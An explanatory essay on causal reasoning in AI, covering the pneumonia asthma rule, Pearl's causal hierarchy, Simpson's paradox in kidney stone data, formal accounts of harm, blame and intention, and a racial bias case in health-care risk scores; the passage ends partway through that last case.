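# Causal reasoning in AI systems and its role in ethical decisions

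## Correlation, causation and the argument about AI

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a disease, whether a policy lowers crime, or whether a patient would have lived under different care. Most machine learning instead finds correlations in past data and uses them to predict new cases. A correlation can be real even if neither thing causes the other. This often doesn't matter for prediction, but it matters when someone acts on the prediction, because a pattern that held while people behaved as usual may not hold once they change what they do. One ethical argument based on this is that AI systems that cannot tell correlation from causation will entrench mistaken beliefs and act against human values, and that feedback will not correct the problem.

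### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced if-then rules, including one that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a newer kind of model to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. The model adds up a separate curve for each fact, plus a few terms for pairs of facts, so a reader can inspect every contribution to the predicted risk. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, slightly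 better than any other model they tried. Like the earlier rules, it associated asthma with a lower risk of death.

The pattern in the data was real. Caruana and colleagues explain that asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. AAAS's later *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* presents this explanation only as what the project's doctors thought probable. The doctors added that asthmatics may notice breathing trouble sooner and so reach care earlier.

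In either version, the prediction fitted the records, but sending patients home based on it would have been dangerous, because these patients did well as a result of being kept in hospital. No patients were sent home on this basis. The project held back its neural networks, although they were its most accurate models. The team reasoned that if the rule-based method had learned the asthma pattern, the networks had surely learned it too, and no one could check them for similar patterns. The team instead used logistic regression, a simpler method in which a person can find the weight on asthma and change it. The 2015 model can be corrected in the same way, and its developers suspected that it also needed correcting for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appeared to lower risk.

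Testing on new patients would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such patterns gives a model high accuracy on the test set. He adds that the unrepaired model would be a good one for a health insurer. It predicts how many asthmatic customers will die given the care they are going to get, which is what the insurer wants to know, but the admitting doctor wants to know what would happen to this patient at home.

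### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work gave the field much of its formal language, sorts questions like these into three levels.

Questions of **association** are about which things occur together. They are written using P(y | x), the probability that Y has the value y among cases where X is observed to have the value x. An example is how likely a patient with a particular symptom is to have a particular disease.

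Questions of **intervention** are about what would happen if somebody acted, such as "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets X to x, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined X.

**Counterfactual** questions are about a case that has already happened, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* writes P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′. Many judgements of harm and blame have this form.

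*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a dice game to show how much seeing and doing can differ. Someone rolls two dice and reports their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference must be zero. But if the reporter writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six.

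Their invented medical example has higher stakes. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug when they see high blood pressure, which only resistant patients in this population show. At the first level, the records make the drug look excellent, because 74% of patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. At the second level, if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody had it. At the third level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had received the drug, so the doctors had chosen well. An official who took their records as a reason to treat everyone would cut survival from about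 44% under the doctors' own policy to 25%.

### Where associations come from

Two things can be correlated for several reasons, and anyone who wants to act on the correlation needs to know which reason applies. One may cause the other. The causation may also run in the opposite direction from the one assumed, which is called *reverse causation*. Fire engines are found at fires because fires bring them, so keeping the engines in their stations would not prevent fires. Both things may have a common cause, called a *confounder*. For example, patients with more resistance to a disease may be more likely to receive a drug and also more likely to recover without it. Finally, the correlation may come from how cases entered the records, which is called a *selection effect*. Suppose two unrelated illnesses can each put a person in hospital. Inpatients without the first illness are more likely to have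 the second than inpatients with the first, since something must have brought them in. Hospital records will then show a negative correlation that does not exist in the general population.

A *causal graph* is a drawing of such a situation, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A *structural causal model* adds the background factors that the model leaves unexplained, a probability for each combination of their values, and a function for each remaining variable. The function determines the variable's value from its direct causes and the background factors that affect it. To compute the result of an intervention do(X = x), one replaces the function for X with the constant x, leaves every other function unchanged and works out the values of the other variables. For a counterfactual, one also infers the background factors from what actually happened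 and keeps them the same. One can therefore use a full structural causal model to answer questions at all three levels.

A causal graph shows what went wrong in the pneumonia case. Arrows run from asthma to intensive care, from intensive care to survival, and from asthma to death. Under the hospitals' usual practice, asthma did lead to better outcomes, because it triggered intensive care. Nothing in the doctors' explanation makes the link between asthma and survival spurious, so "correlation is not causation" is a slightly misleading slogan here. The model failed because it had no variable for care and so did not capture the effect of changing it, as an admission decision does.

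### Kidney stones

Arithmetic can sometimes remove the effect of a common cause, and a study of kidney stones has become the standard illustration. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, and extracorporeal shockwave lithotripsy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) looked at about a thousand patients. They counted a treatment as a success if after three months the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. Shockwaves did best, at 92%, but the illustration concerns the other two treatments, open surgery (treatment A) and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery (treatment B).

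| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment B has the better record overall, but treatment A, open surgery, has the better record with both small and large kidney stones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Confounding*, a post on the website of the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, explains why it happened here. Doctors avoided open surgery, with its risk of complications, unless the stones were very large, so A was used mostly for hard cases and B for easy ones.

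One can see this happen in the calculation. The overall success rate of a treatment is an average of its rates for small and large stones, weighted by how many of *its own* patients had each:

P(success | A) = 0.93 × 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.78

P(success | B) = 0.87 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.23 = 0.83

Only a quarter of A's patients had small stones, against 77% of B's. To find out what would happen if every patient had A, or every patient had B, the two treatments must face the same mix of cases. The natural mix is that of all 700 patients, 357 of whom (51%) had small stones. So one keeps the success rates and changes the weights:

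P(success | do(A)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.83

P(success | do(B)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.78

The ranking flips. *Causal Confirmation Measures* contains the same substitution on the same data and likewise favours A. In general form this is the *adjustment formula*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z ranges over the values of the variable we adjust for, which is stone size in this example. The formula for the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the same except that it has P(z | x) in place of P(z), and this is the only difference between seeing and doing in this example.

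The data in the table cannot justify the formula. It is correct if stone size accounts for every common cause of treatment and outcome, and if the treatment does not affect stone size as doctors recorded it beforehand. Pearl's *back-door criterion* expresses this condition in terms of the graph. The variables adjusted for must not be effects of the treatment, and they must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Each group must also include patients who received each treatment, or a success rate needed for the sum will be missing. Bottou states the underlying assumption differently: the outcome depends on the patient's condition and the procedure through a fixed function that stays the same when doctors start choosing procedures differently.

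The same 700 records that support treatment A would support treatment B if the causal story behind them were different. Suppose the hospitals had assigned the two treatments at random, and the table's columns separated patients who avoided an infection after the operation from patients who caught one. Infection would then be an effect of the treatment and part of how it succeeds or fails. Adjusting for infection would hide that harm, so the right comparison would be the overall rates, 83% for B and 78% for A.

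The original explanation could also be wrong. *Confounding* raises the possibility that an experienced surgeon was available for only some patients, which could have influenced both the choice of operation and its result. The hospitals' figures do not include this, and including it might reverse the conclusion again. Randomisation removes the problem because a coin toss has no common cause with anything in the patient. But it requires doctors to give up choosing the treatment they think is best for each patient, which is often why nobody has run the experiment.

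### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem with the kidney stone data is a general one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which says that data from one level almost never settle all the questions at a higher level without added assumptions. "Almost never" means that if one draws a structural causal model at random from a smooth distribution over all the models of a fixed set of observable variables, the probability of drawing one in which the lower level settles everything above it is zero. Experimental data can settle all counterfactual questions in exceptional cases, for instance where a treatment fixes the outcome with no element of chance. Observational data never settle all questions about interventions, because for every model there is another that produces exactly the same observations but gives different answers about what an action would do.

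An example of theirs shows how this is possible. Half the patients get a treatment, half recover, and the records show no link between treatment and recovery. One explanation is that the treatment does nothing. Treating everybody would then leave recovery at 50%. Another is that a quarter of the patients would recover only if treated, but patients of this kind never happen to get the treatment. Treating everybody would then raise recovery to 75%. Both explanations fit the records equally well because the records contain no treated patient of that kind, and more records of the same sort would not help.

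Researchers can still learn about causes from observation, and Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against reading the theorem as a proof that they can't. Much of their field consists of results that derive an effect from a given graph and a set of observations, such as the adjustment formula. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the subject as a science of the consequences of interventions, which needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Somebody has to supply those assumptions without being able to verify them from the data. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show that no statistical procedure could verify, even in principle, assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions in general. Knowing the order in time of the variables does not change this. Such assumptions can still rest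 on good evidence. The doctors in the London hospitals, for example, knew why they had picked open surgery for some patients, though that kind of evidence does not appear in a table of outcomes.

### How the systems learn

A *predictive model* such as the one for pneumonia is trained on records in which the outcome is already known. Its parameters are adjustable numbers used to calculate a predicted probability from the facts about a case. A training program compares the predictions with the outcomes, changes the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the model on records they had set aside, which for pneumonia were those of 4,352 of the 14,199 patients. The procedure is meant to estimate P(outcome | facts), the probability of the outcome given the facts, which is a measure of association.

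A *language model* learns from text in much the same way. Given a stretch of writing, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on an enormous body of text, the model can write by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Its training target is also a conditional probability, that of the next token given the ones before. But the text includes textbooks, reports of experiments and much ordinary talk about causes. Whether a system can acquire a causal model from such material is an open question that the training target does not settle.

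Developers usually go on to train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers train a second system, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between the scores:

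P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>)

The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model stands in for the human raters during this last stage. Many developers add another kind of reinforcement learning, on mathematics or programming tasks, where a program can check the answer.

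Bareinboim and colleagues sort machine learning by level in a table. They place learning from records at the level of association and reinforcement learning at the level of intervention, because a reinforcement learning system tries actions and receives rewards rather than only observing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a similar table, with a narrower example of intervention: the "multi-armed bandit", a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the resulting reward. RLHF is hard to place in this classification. The system acts by producing an answer, but it learns from a score that represents a person's approval and does not observe what happens to somebody who follows the advice.

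### Four premises

Researchers on causality have put the beginning of the argument in plain terms. Jonas Peters, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, told Communications of the ACM that people often want to improve things and not merely to predict them, and that this is what causal methods are for. Murat Kocaoglu of Purdue University went further in the same article: "You need a causal understanding if you want to make any kind of decisions." Bareinboim blamed the lack of causal capabilities for most of the bottlenecks in AI. Add the ethical conclusion and the claim about feedback, and the full argument has four premises:

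1. **Action.** To act rightly, one needs to know what the available options would bring about.
2. **Learning.** AI systems that learn from records learn associations, which do not supply that knowledge.
3. **Harm.** Such systems therefore spread false causal beliefs and act against human values.
4. **Feedback.** Feedback on what the systems do will not repair this.

Kocaoglu's "any kind of decisions" is defensible, but the causal knowledge need not be in the machine. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast relies on a prediction about rain and on their own understanding of umbrellas. In the pneumonia project, the doctors supplied the knowledge the models lacked. The action premise therefore applies most strongly to systems that decide or give advice without a person to supply that knowledge.

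The hierarchy theorem strongly supports the learning premise if "records" means only observations, but supports it less if the developers build in assumptions or the system runs its own experiments.

The "therefore" in the harm premise is too strong. A system that has learned only associations does no damage when the question is one of prediction, or when the association matches the effect of the action. Harm follows only if someone uses an association to decide what to do and it doesn't match the action's effect. The asthma rule is a clear example of how this could happen, though the team caught the rule before it did.

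The term "feedback" is too broad, as the same hospitals show. Retraining the model on ten thousand more patients who received the usual care would have reproduced the asthma pattern with narrower error bars. Retraining could have revealed the danger if the hospitals had sent asthmatics home on the model's advice and recorded the outcomes, but only after some of those patients had died.

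## Which moral judgements depend on causes

The action premise is that acting rightly requires knowing what the available options would bring about. This seems obvious for a doctor choosing a drug, but less obvious for a witness deciding whether to tell the truth. It takes different amounts of causal knowledge to judge whether an act did good, whether it harmed somebody, who is to blame for it and whether it broke a promise.

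### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Expected benefit is the most straightforward of these. The person choosing gives each possible outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is, and then averages the utilities for each action, weighted by how probable the action would make each outcome:

E[U | do(a)] = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y | do(a)) U(y)

This calculation belongs to Pearl's level of intervention. The kidney stone comparison was an example, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A randomised trial can supply the probabilities even if nobody understands why the treatment works.

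Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that doctors need to know more than this. They imagine a disease that kills half the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Survival under treatment 1 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as under treatment 2, so expected survival gives no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey for this, but their explanation, that treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have lived without it, is plausible.

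To see the difference, one has to compare what happens to each patient with what would have happened to the same patient untreated. In their model, half the patients are robust enough to survive without help, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The three traits are independent of one another. Out of every 100 patients, this gives:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
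|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

For every hundred patients treated, treatment 2 kills ten who would otherwise have lived. That figure depends on the assumption that robust patients are as likely as others to have the allergy. If only patients who would have died anyway had it, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if only robust patients had it, treatment 2 would harm 20 in every hundred. A trial would show 80% survival in all three cases and could not tell them apart, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

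The idea of harm at work here is what philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a quantity. Leaving out the patient's circumstances, the harm done by an action a that led to outcome y, compared with a default action ā, is

h(a, y) = Σ<sub>y\*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y\* | a, y) max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

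The probability in the formula is counterfactual. The "max" keeps only the cases in which she would have done better under the default. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over the default in expected utility equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

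Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter can accept all of this and still call the treatments equally good. Treatment 2 kills ten people per hundred but rescues ten more than treatment 1, so a patient who doesn't know which traits she has faces a 20% chance of death with either. The mathematics doesn't refute that view. Richens and colleagues represent the opposing view by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. The treatments tie when λ is zero, and treatment 1 scores higher when λ is positive. So a doctor needs the counterfactuals only if making a patient worse off is worse than failing to help one, which is roughly the idea behind "first, do no harm".

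The distinction can change a prescription. Richens and colleagues used a model of how people respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials, to find the best daily dose. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg, and a strong aversion to harm (λ = 100) lowered it to 17.3 mg. Accepting a 2% smaller average effect reduced the expected harm by 90%. These harm figures depend on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have responded to a different dose, which the trials could not observe.

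A designer could avoid counterfactuals by telling the system to count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, but this works only while treatment 2 is the more harmful drug. If the population changes, treatment 1 might kill some people through an allergy while treatment 2 merely fails to work for some, with survival still at 80% for both. The outcome records would look the same as before, so retraining on them would change nothing, and the penalty would push the system towards the more harmful drug. Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for choices between a default and at least two other actions, provided that no action's worst outcome is as good as another's best. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in how outcomes come about will lead a system that pursues it to cause needless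 harm. Harm is needless here if another action would do at least as well on average and harm people less. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is.

### When another cause was waiting

The simple counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, gives the wrong answer when something else was about to cause the same damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps are close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone bombs a camp that turns out to be the refugees'. Had it held back, the rebels would have killed the same people, so on the simple account the bombing did not harm them, which is very hard to believe.

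Philosophers call this *pre-emption* and first encountered it in the study of causation. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses the standard example. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy, standing by with his own rock, would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, yet she fails the usual "but-for" test, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it.

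What Suzy did is an *actual cause*, a particular event that brought about another particular event. (That aspirin relieves headaches is a general causal claim. That this aspirin relieved this headache is a claim about actual causation.) Halpern's definition, which both papers use, has three conditions. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. both of them happened;
2. there are some other variables, possibly none, such that if one holds them at the values they actually had and changes X, the outcome does not happen;
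3. X = x contains nothing superfluous, so that dropping a cigarette can cause a fire but dropping a cigarette and sneezing cannot.

In the bottle's causal model, Billy throws exactly when Suzy doesn't, and the bottle shatters if either of them throws. Billy didn't actually throw. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Likewise, in the drone case, if we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb was a cause of their deaths.

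*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still relies on this definition, in an example where a woman's credit could not affect the result because her gender prevented a check on it. One rival definition, in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), counts an event as an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model that leaves out the backup. Someone has to write down a model that includes the backup before applying either definition, and a record of what happened to the bottle would not include Billy.

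Beckers and colleagues define harm in terms of actual causation. An event harms a person if the outcome falls below a *default utility*, a level she could reasonably expect, and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They call the harm *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome.

They apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle in its path, eight seconds away. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, its driver, and he is injured. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. If those were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that with a warning he would have swerved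 and escaped unhurt. If the model includes the warning as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, then the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which options to count and about what Bob would have done with eight seconds' notice.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption differently. They measure harm along chosen causal paths, which lets them count an action's direct effect and ignore its effect on what someone else does next. They think the choice of path has to vary from case to case, and they use two stories to show why. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him to spare him the torture. The two stories have the same causal model with different labels,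 but Alice seems to harm Bob only in the robbery. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to pick the paths can tailor the result.

Richens and colleagues answer with a counterexample to the definition of Beckers and colleagues. An officer fails to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. When we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter never fired, the officer's inaction counts as an actual cause of the death, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed a man he had no chance of saving. I doubt that one formula can capture everything people mean by harm, and researchers have not settled on one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still presents the causal and counterfactual accounts side by side.

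### Worse off than what?

Both definitions of harm need a baseline, and a causal model does not contain one. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues get this result by setting the default utility to Robin's utility without new clubs. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season, they raise the default, and keeping the clubs becomes a harm. Withholding a tip likewise harms a waiter in the United States, where much of his income comes from tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

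Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default level of utility, but choosing that default raises the same issue. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 does nothing, and the patient dies. A bystander also does nothing, and another patient dies. The natural comparison for the doctor is with giving the treatment, so the doctor's inaction did harm. The bystander's inaction did no harm, because the natural comparison there is with doing nothing, though one may still think badly of him. The two cases have the same causal structure but differ in what each person owed the patient.

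The baseline also changes the figures for the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare each treatment with all the other options, not only with no treatment. They calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues calculate 0% and 10%. Of the 20% who die under treatment 1, four-fifths would have lived under treatment 2, which gives the 16%. The 20% for treatment 2 is everyone it kills, including people the disease would have killed anyway, because the allergy killed them first. Both analyses rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

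Richens and colleagues reply that doctors usually judge the harms of a medicine against a placebo. On their view, a patient whom treatment 1 fails to save has missed a benefit. This seems right for describing a drug's side effects, but less so for a doctor who could tell in advance which patient needed which drug. Richens and colleagues allow that a comparison with the best available option may suit that case. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares an action with an alternative that does worse on average, and counts the share of people who would have done better under the alternative.

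Even when people agree on how much harm a policy does, they still have to judge how that harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 by the same amount. Under one policy the victims are random, and under the other they all come from one poor minority. Most people would not regard the two policies as equally acceptable.

### Blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a *degree of blameworthiness* between 0 and 1. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, they begin with how much more likely the action made the outcome:

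δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

They then reduce this if the alternative would have cost the agent more, by multiplying it by

(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is the cost of an action to the agent and N, which must be larger than any of these costs, sets how little cost counts as an excuse. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying in his place, a low N makes Bob hardly blameworthy for Tom's death.

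Blame applies to particular outcomes. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If someone pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth person's risk of death will fall to 0.2. Someone who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths. For the sixth death, their degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if pulling the lever has no downside.

These are the probabilities the agent assigned, or should have assigned, before acting. If a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition, without having read the leaflet that warned of this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading it. Judging blame therefore requires knowledge of interventions and of what the agent should have known, but not a counterfactual about the particular victim.

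As a result, an agent can cause a death or do harm without being blameworthy for it. If the drone's only options were to bomb or hold back, bombing could not have made the refugees' deaths more likely. They would die either way if the camp was theirs, and bombing would save them if it was the rebels'. The drone's degree of blameworthiness for their deaths is therefore zero, even though the bombing caused them. It would be above zero if the drone could also have waited for a clearer picture and waiting would have improved the refugees' chances.

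Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a similar result is reasonable for a murderer, Jones, who poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, their definition gives Jones zero blameworthiness for a death he both caused and intended. They point out that in realistic cases the backup is never certain. Many readers will think Jones deserves blame however reliable Black was. For them, the definition measures only one part of blame, which is how much difference Jones could expect to make.

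### Means and side effects

Intention matters too, and philosophers often study it through the *trolley problem*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and they will survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. Most people think it reasonable to pull the lever in the ordinary case, and people typically judge it less permissible in the loop. The causal graphs differ as follows:

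- **Ordinary case:** man dies ← lever → five live
- **Loop:** lever → trolley hits man → trolley stops → five live, with another arrow from "trolley hits man" to "man dies"

A *means* lies on the causal path from the action to the goal, while a *side effect* lies on a branch off that path. In the ordinary trolley case, the man's death is a side effect, and the plan would still work if he jumped clear. In the loop case, the plan works only if the trolley hits him, so the collision is a means.

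Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this into a test of what an agent intends. They suppose that an outcome will take the value the action would give it, whatever the agent does, and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. If not, the agent was acting for the sake of that outcome. In the ordinary case, the agent would still pull the lever to save the five if the man were going to die anyway, but would have no reason to pull it if the five were going to survive anyway. The agent therefore intended to save the five and did not intend the death. The full definition also covers uncertainty and agents with several goals, and it assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility given its own beliefs and preferences.

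In the loop case, if the collision is fixed as happening, the trolley stops whether or not the agent pulls the lever. The agent no longer needs to pull it, and therefore intended the trolley to hit the man. If the man's death is a separate variable and only that is fixed, the agent still has to pull the lever, because a death by itself doesn't stop a trolley. In this model, the agent intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both being hit and dying, the agent intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they conclude that intention depends on the choice of model.

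The distinction has moral weight in the *doctrine of double effect*. The doctrine permits an action with bad effects if the agent intends the good effects, does not intend the bad ones as an end or as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. A table of actions and outcomes is not enough to apply this rule. In both trolley cases, pulling the lever kills one and saves five, and leaving it kills five and spares one. The cases differ only in the steps between the lever and the outcome, so they could not be distinguished even by perfect experiments on the lever that recorded only who lived.

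### Duties that seem to need no forecast

*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) lists notions that researchers have defined through interventions on a causal model, among them blame, discrimination and harm. The list does not include promising, lying and consent, which are the basis of a serious objection to the action premise. A woman who promised to return a book on Friday needs to know that she promised and that today is Friday, a man who wants to avoid lying needs to know what he believes, and a surgeon whose patient has refused an operation needs to know that the patient refused. None of them has to predict anything. Immanuel Kant held in 1797 that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. On such a view, a system could treat people rightly by recognising promises, lies and refusals. Systems that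 learn associations are often good at this kind of task, classification, but experiments are needed to establish how well language models make such judgements.

The definitions of harm give the objection some support. Richens and colleagues point out that a shop clerk who withholds golf clubs from a customer who has already paid for them harms that customer, while a friend who decides not to give someone the same clubs as a present does not harm that person. Calculating the harm therefore requires knowing who owes what to whom, and no causal graph supplies that information.

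The usual reply is that duties are easy to state without causal knowledge but often hard to follow without it. Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false, and a true sentence can do that. Among the patients that Caruana and colleagues studied, people with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others. An asthmatic with pneumonia who is told only this may well conclude that she can stay at home instead of going to hospital. To avoid misleading her, a speaker has to predict what effect the sentence will have on her beliefs. Under the test for intention, the speaker meant to produce that effect if they would not have said the sentence without it.

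Judgements about promises and consent also depend on causes. Someone who has promised to keep a neighbour's plants alive has to know what keeps plants alive, and on the account of Beckers and colleagues, failing to water them can count as a cause of the harm. A patient can give informed consent to an operation only if somebody tells her its likely effects, so the surgeon has to know them. Consent is also invalid if a threat produced it. Whether it did is a question of actual causation, and if the patient would have agreed without the threat, the case is one of pre-emption.

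The reply does not cover everything. Stating what one believes to be false is a lie even if the listener sees through it, so one can avoid lying without predicting how the listener will react. Respecting a refusal requires no prediction either. Where a duty does depend on causal knowledge, someone may have put that knowledge into a rule beforehand. Software that stops a pharmacist from dispensing two drugs together only has to match their names, because the people who wrote the rule already knew what the combination does to a patient.

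The action premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all right action. It holds where the rightness of an act depends on what the act does to people. In those cases, average trial results are enough to judge expected benefit, but judgements about individual harm and double effect require knowledge of counterfactuals and intermediate steps. A medical assistant could perfectly follow fixed rules against lying and overriding refusals and still have no basis for telling an asthmatic patient whether it is safe to stay at home.

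## When a proxy makes a decision unfair

The asthma rule is only partial evidence for the harm premise, because the team caught it before it hurt anyone. Researchers studying fairness have better evidence. They have spent years examining systems that rank people for loans, jobs and medical care, some of which were in use at the time. In one of the clearest cases, American hospitals wanted to know which patients needed the most care, but their software predicted which patients would cost the most money. Cost was a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters.

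### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outsiders can rarely study how such products work, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records.

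The patients attended a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software gave each patient a risk score every year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put the patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. To estimate the effect on admissions, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of those selected automatically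 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

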